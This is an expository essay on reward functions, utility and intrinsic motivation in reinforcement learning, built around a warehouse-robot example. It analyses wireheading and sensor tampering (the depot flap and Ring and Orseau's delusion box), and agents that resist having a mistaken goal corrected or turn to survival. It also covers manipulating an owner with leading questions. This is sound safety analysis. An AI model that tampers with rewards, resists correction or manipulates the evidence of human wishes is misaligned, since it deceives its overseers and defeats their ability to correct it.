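The most common explanation in economics is that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the utility of $n$ parcels is $\sqrt{n}$, five for certain are worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but violate temporal γ-indifference, because the value of the next parcel depends on how many have already arrived. Skalse and Abate prove that this violation is unavoidable if the discount factor is at least 0.5. In that case, if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable path in the same order, their returns differ only in scale and starting point, so one return cannot be a curved function of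 the other. Adding a count of delivered parcels to the state makes a Markov reward possible again, with 1 for the first parcel, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can also express these preferences in an environment where each state has only one possible past, but they object that building it requires detailed knowledge of that environment.

A goal that penalizes variance can't always be written as a reward, even with a larger state. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They trace the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and solve it by enlarging the state. But penalties on variance can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose the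 owner scores a lottery by the expected number of parcels minus 0.2 times the variance. Ten parcels for certain score higher than nine for certain. If each option instead has a 50% chance of being replaced by an empty shift, the ten score 5 − 5 = 0 and the nine score 4.5 − 4.05 = 0.45, so the preference reverses. Adding memory can't fix this, because no expected utility ranks lotteries the way this rule does.

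The choices people usually make in the Allais gambles also violate independence, and Abel and colleagues cite these choices as a reason to look for other ways to describe goals. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals are distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing them, so an irrational choice doesn't necessarily mean the goal is irrational. This answer is convincing when a person regrets the choice once the inconsistency is explained, but less convincing when they understand the argument and still want the certain million.

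### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate identify another group of goals, which they call modal tasks. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require a robot to go back, only to keep that possible. Suppose a robot goes through a one-way door in a warehouse, drives to a shelf and stays there. It has obeyed the instruction if the warehouse has a back exit near the shelf, and broken it otherwise. The robot's observations and actions are the same in both cases, so a reward computed from them must be the same too.

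Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an ordinary reward in any one known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the modal part makes no real difference. In a known warehouse, for example, the designer can list the places from which the agent cannot get back to the start and attach a penalty to each. Modal tasks violate the assumption in Bowling and colleagues' analysis that a goal is a preference over histories and makes no reference to the environment, but they need not violate any of the five axioms. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* contains a related theorem that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them.

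A defender can reply that the designer may know more than the robot. If the building's floor plan counts as part of the designer's observations, the two histories differ and can receive different rewards. Skalse and Abate consider this kind of solution laborious and contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in environments that the designer doesn't know. They also explain that such goals are worth having because a robot that learned in an imperfect simulation should be safer if it avoids places where an accident could easily happen, not only the accidents that the simulation included.

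Sometimes what could have happened matters for its own sake. An owner with one antique and two equally deserving customers may prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either customer outright. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good outcomes can't be better than both. The standard reply is to include the toss in the history, so that "the customer won it fairly" and "the owner simply picked that customer" count as different outcomes. Pitis notes that people often consider unrealised alternatives when they judge what happened, so he hesitates to start from preferences over single paths at all. But if a designer can always make outcomes more detailed until a conflict disappears, the axioms rule out fewer and fewer goals.

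### What does a reward of 7 mean?

Abel and Ho compare goals with sentences. A sentence has a form, its syntax, and a meaning, its semantics, and sentences with different forms can have the same meaning. In their account, a reward is part of a goal's form. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and neither does a utility of 17. The meaning of a reward function is the preference over policies that it produces once someone has decided how to add up the rewards and how to treat chance.

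Very different rewards can therefore express the same goal. Suppose a designer wants to speed up learning and gives the robot a bonus of 1 whenever it moves from the aisles into the hall in front of the depot. Without a penalty for moving back, the robot can go in and out 100 times and collect 100 without delivering anything. With a penalty of 1 and no discounting, each round trip adds up to 0. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged in general. Each place has a fixed score, and the agent receives the new place's score minus the old one's. The robot should then do the same thing with or without the bonuses, but it may learn much faster with them.

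Abel and Ho list other ways to express goals, including logical conditions, limits and short programs that produce rewards. These differ in which preferences they can express and in how easily an algorithm can work with them. Markov rewards are popular largely because algorithms can compute values from them efficiently, rather than because of what people want.

A proof that a goal can be written as a reward does not show whether anything inside the agent has that form. Bowling and colleagues remark that if the reward hypothesis is true, any system able to achieve all our goals must maximise reward "at least implicitly". A STRIPS planner does this implicitly when it finds a plan that puts parcel 12 in the depot. An observer can assign 1 to success and 0 to failure, but the planner stores a goal condition and a list of facts, not a reward.

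The agent also doesn't have to observe the reward, just as the robot never received the foreman's button presses. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to see more than the agent and to compute the rewards from those extra observations.

An agent trained on a correct reward may not learn the goal in the form the designer wrote it. A robot trained to keep to the same side at both doors may simply learn to keep left. It earns the full reward on every trip without comparing the two doors. If a pallet later forces it to the right at the east door, it will still keep left at the west door.

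## What changes when an agent evaluates outcomes for itself?

A planner doesn't need a reward signal, but it can still plan to get one. Suppose the sensor at the depot door is a flap that passing parcels push down, and the robot can also hold it down with its gripper. With ten steps left in the shift, the robot can either deliver two parcels and receive two signals, or hold the flap down and receive ten signals without delivering anything.

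Two robots with the same world model agree on all these predictions. A **signal-maximising planner** chooses the plan with the most expected signals, so it holds the flap down, which yields ten signals rather than two. A **state-evaluating planner** applies its present utility function, here the number of parcels in the depot, to the states it predicts. It moves parcels, because that puts two in the depot and holding the flap puts none there. It also predicts that holding the flap would bring ten signals, but its utility function gives signals no weight. It can still use signals as evidence. One that arrives while its gripper is elsewhere probably means that a parcel went through, but one it causes by holding the flap is not evidence of a parcel.

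A better world model can make the first robot behave worse. Suppose the robot isn't sure that the flap will stay down, and a failed attempt would waste the whole shift. If the trick works with probability $p$, it brings $10p$ signals on average, so the robot tries it once $p$ exceeds 0.2. A robot that knew too little about flaps to expect that much from the trick would keep delivering parcels.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour **wireheading**, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same contrast with chess. A chess agent with a utility function over board positions tries to reach a winning position, while a reward-maximising agent tries to make its sensors register the highest reward.

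### Utility over histories

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that applies its own utility function to possible histories of actions and observations. This **observation-utility agent** picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{\text{now}}, a)\,U(h)$$

where $h_{\text{now}}$ is the history so far and $h$ is a complete history that might follow. The definition shows that an agent can pursue something other than its reward signal. It doesn't show that $U$ captures what the designer wants, because a $U$ that adds up the signals turns the agent back into a signal-maximiser.

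Histories include the agent's own actions, so $U$ can take those actions into account. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) regard this as the main advantage of utility functions over reward. The warehouse owner could write a $U$ that counts a signal only if the robot wasn't holding the flap at the time. But the robot might then wedge the flap down with a broom, and the owner would have to exclude that too.

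### The delusion box

An agent that computes its own utility still has an incentive to cheat if that utility depends only on what it observes. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) shows this with an imaginary device called the **delusion box**, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to turn any observation into any other. The paper considers four idealised agents that differ in what gives them utility.

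The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward it observes, between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\bar r$ be its average reward from honest behaviour and $P$ the probability it assigns to the box's existence. If the box exists, programming it to show a reward of 1 brings 1 per step. Ring and Orseau compare this with a generous estimate of honest behaviour, which earns $\bar r$ if the box exists and a perfect 1 if it doesn't. The agent must therefore use the box by the time that

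$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For the warehouse robot, with $\bar r = 0.2$, this threshold is 0.56.

The goal-seeking agent computes its own utility, which is 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached the goal and halves with every step of delay. It also uses the box. If actually reaching the goal would take six steps and the box can display the required observations in two, the box is the better choice when its probability of success exceeds $2^{2-6}$, or one in sixteen. Likewise, a robot whose utility depends on camera images of a full depot could hold a photograph of one in front of its camera.

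An agent that gets utility from correct predictions also uses the box, to show itself a predictable sequence of observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box constantly, because observations it has programmed teach it nothing more about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" and don't claim to have proved them all as theorems. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box.

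They then allow the environment to rewrite the agent's program. In a special case, the only possible replacement is a useless program that always does the same thing. Once the reward-maximiser has set the box to show a reward of 1, it can lose reward only if something replaces its program, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. Similarly, a robot holding down the flap no longer needs parcels but has a strong reason to stop anyone who comes to move it.

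### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy in two steps. The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states in that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, including things the agent can't see. A robot with such a utility function estimates how many parcels are in the depot from everything it has seen and done. If it has just put a photograph of a full depot in front of its camera, the model takes that into account, so the photograph doesn't raise the estimate.

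Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples. In one, the agent directly observes a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value, and it can overwrite its own observations. If it keeps watching, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it must guess blindly and averages 0.5. In the other example, the agent must match a variable that it never observes directly, and it again does better by leaving its observations alone.

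Hibbard says the two examples are only demonstrations and don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. In both, the agent gains utility by guessing something it can't change, so accurate observation directly increases its utility. A delivery robot benefits from accuracy only because it would deliver fewer parcels if blinded. Hibbard also notes that if the environment is fully predictable, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

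### Present and future utility functions

An agent that can't profit from deceiving its senses may still be able to change its goal. Suppose the warehouse robot finds a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 at every step, whatever happens. After the change, every action is equally good by the robot's new standard, so let us assume that it stands still. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways in which an agent might evaluate such a command:

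$$V_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$V_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$V_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, and $u_{k+1}$ is its utility function after step $k$. The expectation marked "same" assumes that the agent's present policy will choose all its future actions, while the one marked "real" accounts for the fact that a modified agent will choose differently. With ten steps left and no discounting, the three agents score the robot's options as follows.

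| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future actions from | Keep the goal and work | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its present policy | 2 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 2 | 2 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will then have | 2 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that changing to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for any hedonistic agent, even if it correctly predicts its future actions. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it expects to go on delivering parcels afterward, so it might rewrite or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses the command because standing still is worth nothing under its current utility function.

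Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard had proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues show that the realistic agent is safe even when it breaks ties arbitrarily.

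The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and what would follow. The theorem doesn't cover tampering with observations. A realistic robot whose present utility function counts signals will refuse to rewrite that function but will still hold down the flap. The robot will avoid both kinds of cheating only if its utility function is about parcels and it judges the future by that same function. These proofs don't show whether trained systems tamper in practice, which is an empirical question.

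### Defending a mistake

A realistic agent judges every change by its present utility function, so it protects a wrong goal as firmly as a right one. Suppose the owner told the robot to count deliveries but forgot about breakages. The robot delivers ten parcels per shift and breaks four of them. The owner now wants to install a corrected function that subtracts 3 for each breakage, which would make the robot slow down, deliver seven parcels and break none.

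Careful work scores much better under the corrected function, 7 to −2. But the correction lowers the robot's score under its present function from 10 to 7, so the robot would give up almost three deliveries per shift to prevent the correction, even if it understood that the owner had made a mistake. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem of **corrigibility**, the property of accepting correction. They add that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

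### What does "parcel" refer to?

A utility function over parcels also needs a way to identify parcels in the robot's model. The designer can't point to them in advance if the robot hasn't learned the model yet. Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification, such as a description or a set of photographs, to match to structures in the model once it has one. The specification may match nothing or several things. Even an agent that has the right goal and doesn't deceive itself can make mistakes if its model is wrong about a particular object. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

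The model's concepts may change too. A robot might first learn that parcels are boxes with labels, and later that staff sometimes pack three orders into one box or split one order between two boxes. If one box with three orders arrives, the robot's old utility function doesn't determine whether that is one delivery or three. Researchers call such a change in the agent's basic concepts an **ontological crisis**.

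*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces many such difficulties to the fact that a real agent is part of the environment it acts on. Standard models of rational action place the agent outside the world, where it doesn't have to reason about its own parts. But the warehouse robot's sensor, memory and stored utility function are physical parts of the world, as is the owner who corrects it, so the robot's actions can affect them all. Demski calls the resulting problem **stable pointers to value**. The problem is how a designer can make an agent's goal refer to what people want, and keep referring to it, when the agent can influence everything that connects the two.

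### Demski's bridge

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers teaching a system to build bridges from labelled examples. If a classifier learns to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images, the system can satisfy it by playing a fake video in front of the camera. Designers can add examples of such videos, labelled as failures, but they can't anticipate every trick the system might discover as it keeps learning.

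A better arrangement, similar to Hibbard's, has the system learn a model of the world just by trying to predict well, while a separate classifier learns which states of that model count as bridge-building. A new trick with a screen should then fail because the model contains no bridge. This arrangement also helps in an ontological crisis. When the model changes, the system can retrain the classifier on the original examples, described in the new concepts.

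Teaching a system its goal through labelled examples has a flaw that more examples can't remove. The system may conclude that the goal is to be in one of the situations that people recorded and labelled as examples of the goal in order to train it. This hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. Suppose the warehouse owner labels 1,000 recordings and makes ten mistakes. "A parcel reached the depot" matches 990 labels, while "the owner labelled this recording as a delivery" matches all 1,000. A robot that adopts the second hypothesis has a reason to interfere with the recordings or the labels. The owner can't rule it out with a counterexample, because that recording would have to be labelled both as a delivery and as not a delivery.

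Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the hypotheses. For example, they could classify imaginary cases in which a bridge exists but nobody is there to label it, since the two hypotheses disagree about those cases. This requires the system to explain its learned concepts in terms that people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself.

He also discusses **approval-directed agents**, which choose each action by how much a person would approve of it, without planning to maximise approval over time. The owner would presumably disapprove if the robot proposed holding down the flap. But the robot needs a trustworthy model of the owner's judgement, and it may perform worse than agents that plan ahead.

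### Uncertainty about the utility function

A third remedy is to build the agent so that it doesn't know its exact goal. Dewey's paper also describes such a **value learner**, which has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each one a probability that depends on the history. It chooses the action that maximises

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_{\text{now}}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to count only deliveries or to also subtract 3 for each breakage. It can work fast, work carefully, or ask the owner first and make one fewer delivery.

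| Plan | If only deliveries count | If each breakage costs 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: 10 delivered, 4 broken | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Careful: 7 delivered, none broken | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ask, then choose the better plan | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |

The robot asks the question, which a robot certain that only deliveries count would have seen as a waste of time. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, when agents are uncertain of their own values, pausing to refine them has strictly positive expected utility.

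The owner's answer is useful information to the robot in the table because one fixed formula determines how the robot uses whatever it learns. The warning that a realistic agent will want to stop learning applies to a different design, in which learning replaces the agent's utility function with a new one, because an agent guided by its current function has no reason to want that replacement.

Whether the remedy works depends on the rule for $P(U \mid h)$. Suppose the robot can ask a leading question that always gets the answer "only deliveries count", and the rule treats that answer as true. The robot then expects a score of 9 from asking the leading question and working fast, compared with 7.5 from asking an honest question. If the rule accounts for the fact that the owner would have given this answer in any case, the probabilities stay at one half and the robot expects only 6 from asking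 the leading question.

Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, the agent hacks the system that feeds it rewards, and an agent that judges outcomes by its present utility function avoids this. The hard problem remains because a designer has to define what counts as evidence of human wishes, and an agent can usually manipulate that evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that learn the true utility function from a reward signal, and finds that without restrictions they are no better than reward-maximisers at avoiding wireheading. The agent it proposes may choose only among actions that the paper calls consistency preserving.

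Averaging utility functions also requires putting them on a common scale. If all the numbers in the "only deliveries count" column were ten times as large, fast work would average 49 and careful work 38.5, so a robot choosing between the two would work fast. The pool must also contain a function close to the right one, since the robot can't learn a function it never considers, however much evidence it gets.

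### AIXI with other goals

In 2000, Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no real computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward.

AIXI maximises a signal, so its standard version has the same incentive as the robot that holds down the flap. Earlier variants used particular utility functions, including Hibbard's and one based on gaining knowledge. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops a general theory in which the agent can have any continuous utility function over histories, with or without rewards.

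"Continuous" means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines the whole history's utility to any desired precision. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ earns $1 - 1/t$. The agent should press the button eventually, but at every step it would do better to wait one more step. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

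Another difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict the beginning of a history and then stop, which leaves some probability unassigned to any continuation. This missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying, in which case the designer must assign utilities to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting it instead as the agent's ignorance of what happens next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and evaluates each policy by its worst case.

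Whether an agent treats the end of its predictions as death or as ignorance can change what it does. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Rewards at step $t$ have a weight of $2^{-t}$. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If stopping means death, and death gives no further reward, always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3. If stopping means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, even the worst continuation gives 1 per step. This adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so the agent chooses the risky action.

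When 0 is the lowest possible reward, interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death gives the same value as assuming the worst continuation, because both give no further reward. With negative rewards, the death interpretation can make an agent suicidal, since dying avoids further losses. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

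Their theory would let a designer give AIXI a utility function that ignores every signal the agent causes by holding down a flap. The designer would still have to define that function in terms of actions and observations, and make it track the parcels in the depot.

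## What makes motivation intrinsic, and what does it achieve?

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. He argued that monkeys must have an intrinsic drive to manipulate things, and the term "intrinsically motivated" seems to date from his paper. Researchers have since tried to give machines a similar drive, so that a robot, for example, would explore a warehouse before anyone told it what to deliver.

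### Puzzles without pay

Harlow's monkeys didn't fit the leading theory of the time, in which the psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Anything else could motivate an animal only if the animal had learned to associate it with meeting those needs. On this view, a monkey that likes puzzles must have learned that puzzles lead to food or something similar.

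In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence that turned psychologists against the view that exploration derives from drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and they will cross electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Learned associations also fade if the food stops coming, whereas the appeal of exploring persists. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity, concluded that exploration was unlikely to derive from such drives.

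In 1959 Robert White proposed that animals and people are motivated to deal competently with their surroundings. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later developed the definition most psychologists now use. A person is intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate result, such as pay.

### Inside the agent, or about the agent

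Engineers who borrowed the word "intrinsic" often conflated two distinctions. The first is whether an evaluation is computed inside or outside the agent. The second is whether it assigns value to the activity itself, including what the agent learns from it, or to a separate result. All four combinations are possible in the warehouse.

| | Values the robot's own activity or learning | Values a separate result |
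|---|---|---|
| **Computed inside** | The robot scores each trip by how much its map improved | The robot applies its own utility function to the parcels it predicts will reach the depot |
| **Computed outside** | An engineer's server compares the robot's maps before and after a trip and sends it a score | The depot sensor sends a 1 for each parcel |

Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* why intrinsic motivation can't be defined by where the reward is computed. An animal's brain generates all its reward signals, including the one for food, which depends on both the food outside and how hungry the animal is. A reward for curiosity likewise depends on both outside events and how well the animal could predict them. An agent that calculates its own score may therefore still be working for a separate result, as LeCun's agent is when its "intrinsic cost" measures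 damage.

From here on, "intrinsic reward" means a reward in the table's left-hand column. The agent receives it for some feature of its own activity, learning, knowledge or control, no matter where the reward is calculated.

### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Singh and colleagues asked why evolution would give an animal rewards for play at all, when only survival and reproduction count in the end. They turned this into a design problem. Let $F(h)$ be the fitness of a whole life history $h$, by whatever measure the designer cares about. An agent $A$ learns from a reward function $r$ in an environment $E$ drawn from a distribution $P$. The **optimal reward** is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

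$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The agent tries to maximise $r$ and does not need to receive $F$. In the warehouse, $F$ might be the owner's count of parcels over a year and $r$ the signal from which the robot learns. A designer can always set $r$ equal to $F$, so the optimal reward never does worse than using fitness as the reward, and it can do better when the agent has limits.

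One experiment put an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. When food was available, every closed box contained some. The food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat immediately. Fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned numbers to combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

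In the harder version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for a meal, −0.01 when the agent was hungry and had just opened a box, and −0.05 when it was hungry at other times. Opening a box was therefore slightly better than doing nothing, even when the box was empty. The agent played with the boxes during the foodless half of its life and had learned to reach them by the time food arrived. It then moved back and forth between the two and ate from both. With the best reward function that rewarded only eating, the agent mostly waited beside one box. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even longer, but those agents spent too little time eating.

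The second experiment gave an even larger advantage to a reward that differed from fitness. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two, and the bird couldn't see it from a distance. The bird planned with a model it learned, but the model wrongly assumed that the current observation contained everything relevant. It therefore predicted food in places where the bird had eaten before. The researchers considered rewards of the form

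$$r = \beta_F \cdot [\text{just ate}] + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term pays for doing something it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on non-recent actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
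| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck and did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell studied couldn't have solved this, because they don't change which behaviour is best, and the best behaviour under the bird's flawed model was the wrong one. The bird needed a reward that persistently changed what it did. With unlimited time and a suitable representation of its surroundings, it could have learned to maximise fitness from a reward only for eating. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who hold that a creature that understood the world perfectly would do best by valuing only descendants, while one that didn't would gain from also valuing things like food and sex.

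### A continuum of rewards

Singh and colleagues conclude from these results that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Both exist because they raised fitness across many environments, and they differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to it. Sex contributes more directly to reproductive success than childhood play does, but both, like eating, are only means to it.

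This account explains well where rewards come from, but it makes the classification depend on the purpose of the design. If the warehouse owner wants deliveries, a reward for exploring contributes to that goal only indirectly. If the owner wants a map of the building, the same reward contributes almost directly, even though the robot's calculations might be identical. Classifying rewards by their content avoids this dependence, since a reward for a better map concerns the robot's own knowledge whatever the owner wants. An engineer can use both classifications, one to describe how directly a reward serves the purpose of the design and the other to describe what the reward is for.

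### Four ways to reward curiosity

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to count its visits. If $N(s)$ is the number of times it has been in state $s$, including the present visit, a common bonus is

$$r = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The bonus for the fourth visit to an aisle is half the bonus for the first, and by the hundredth visit it is a tenth. A robot with this bonus tends to visit each aisle in turn, favouring those it has seen least. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so in 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues estimated a "pseudo-count" from how much the probability a predictor assigns to an image rises after the predictor sees that image once more.

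Prediction error pays the agent for being wrong about what happens next:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \hat\phi_{t+1} - \phi_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_{t+1}$ is a list of features of the next observation and $\hat\phi_{t+1}$ is the agent's prediction of it. Rewarding the prediction error sends the robot to places it can't yet predict well. A variant, random network distillation, measures how badly one network predicts the output of another network with fixed random weights. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and falls as they become familiar.

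Learning progress pays for the reduction in error instead:

$$r = L(\text{old model}) - L(\text{new model})$$

where $L$ is the prediction error of each model on the same experience. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced rewards of this kind in the early 1990s. As Barto and colleagues stress, his agent earns nothing for correct predictions, only for improving them. A robot should therefore lose interest in whatever it has already learned, and in whatever it can't learn.

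Information gain, which active inference uses in planning, can also serve as a reward for each observation. If $p_{t-1}(w)$ and $p_t(w)$ are the probabilities of a possible world $w$ before and after the observation, then

$$r = \sum_w p_t(w)\,\log_2\frac{p_t(w)}{p_{t-1}(w)}$$

A notice that tells the robot which of two equally likely depots is open gives it 1 bit.

### The noisy television

The four rewards diverge when part of the world is random. Suppose a screen in aisle 3 shows one of 16 pictures at random every second, and the robot already knows that all 16 are equally likely. The table compares the rewards for looking at the screen and at a blank wall, after 1,600 looks at each, and for a first look at the depot notice. Prediction error is measured here as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the robot gave to what it saw.

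| Reward | Blank wall | Random screen | New notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.025 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Surprise | 0 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

A robot that maximises surprise stays in front of the screen, because it gets 4 bits of surprise every second and can never learn to predict the next picture. Researchers call this the **noisy-television problem**. A count bonus shrinks with time but is still larger for the screen than for the wall. Learning progress and information gain avoid this problem in principle. In practice the robot has to estimate them, and it may take a long time to find out that the screen is random.

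Yuri Burda and colleagues showed the problem in 2018 by adding a screen to a virtual maze and letting an agent change the picture on it. The agent, which was rewarded for its prediction errors, then took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

Rewards for novelty nevertheless produced some well-known successes in video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare, Bellemare's agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same method without a novelty bonus explored two. In 2018, random network distillation exceeded average human performance on the game. These older agents combined curiosity with the game's own score, so their results show that a bonus can help when external reward is rare, but they aren't evidence that curiosity alone leads to useful behaviour.

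### Skills and future possibilities

Other objectives reward what an agent can do. DIAYN, whose name stands for "Diversity Is All You Need", gives the agent a random label $z$, called a skill, at the start of each run. A second network tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns

$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

where $q$ is the network's probability for the correct label and $p$ is the label's probability before anyone has seen the run. With 50 equally likely labels, a state that reveals nothing earns 0 and one that reveals the label completely earns $\log_2 50$, or 5.64 bits. The agent also gets a bonus for varying its actions within each skill. One label might come to mean driving to the charging bay and another circling aisle 6. The formula doesn't require the skills to be useful, however. Fifty positions of the gripper in the same corner would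 earn full marks for distinguishability if the network could tell them apart.

The **maximum occupancy principle**, proposed by Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues in 2024, rewards varied actions and varied consequences:

$$r = \alpha\,H(A \mid s) + \beta\,H(S' \mid s,a)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and $S'$ is the next state. If $\beta = 0$, $\alpha = 1$ and the robot chooses among four actions with equal probability, it earns 2 bits per step, which gives a discounted total of 200 bits if the discount factor is 0.99. If it falls down a lift shaft and can no longer act, it earns nothing more. So it has reason to avoid the shaft and keep its battery charged, although the reward has no term for either. With a positive $\beta$, random next states also earn reward, so the noisy television becomes attractive again.

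**Empowerment** measures how much influence the agent's next action can have on what follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information that the next state provides about the action, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Each action has only one possible result from a given cell, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different cells the robot can occupy after one step.

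| Position | Cells after one step | Empowerment | Cells after two steps | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore moves out of corners onto open floor. If the floor is so slippery that the robot slides at random whatever action it takes, its empowerment is 0, however many cells it might end up in. The noisy television doesn't increase empowerment either, unless the robot can control it with the remote.

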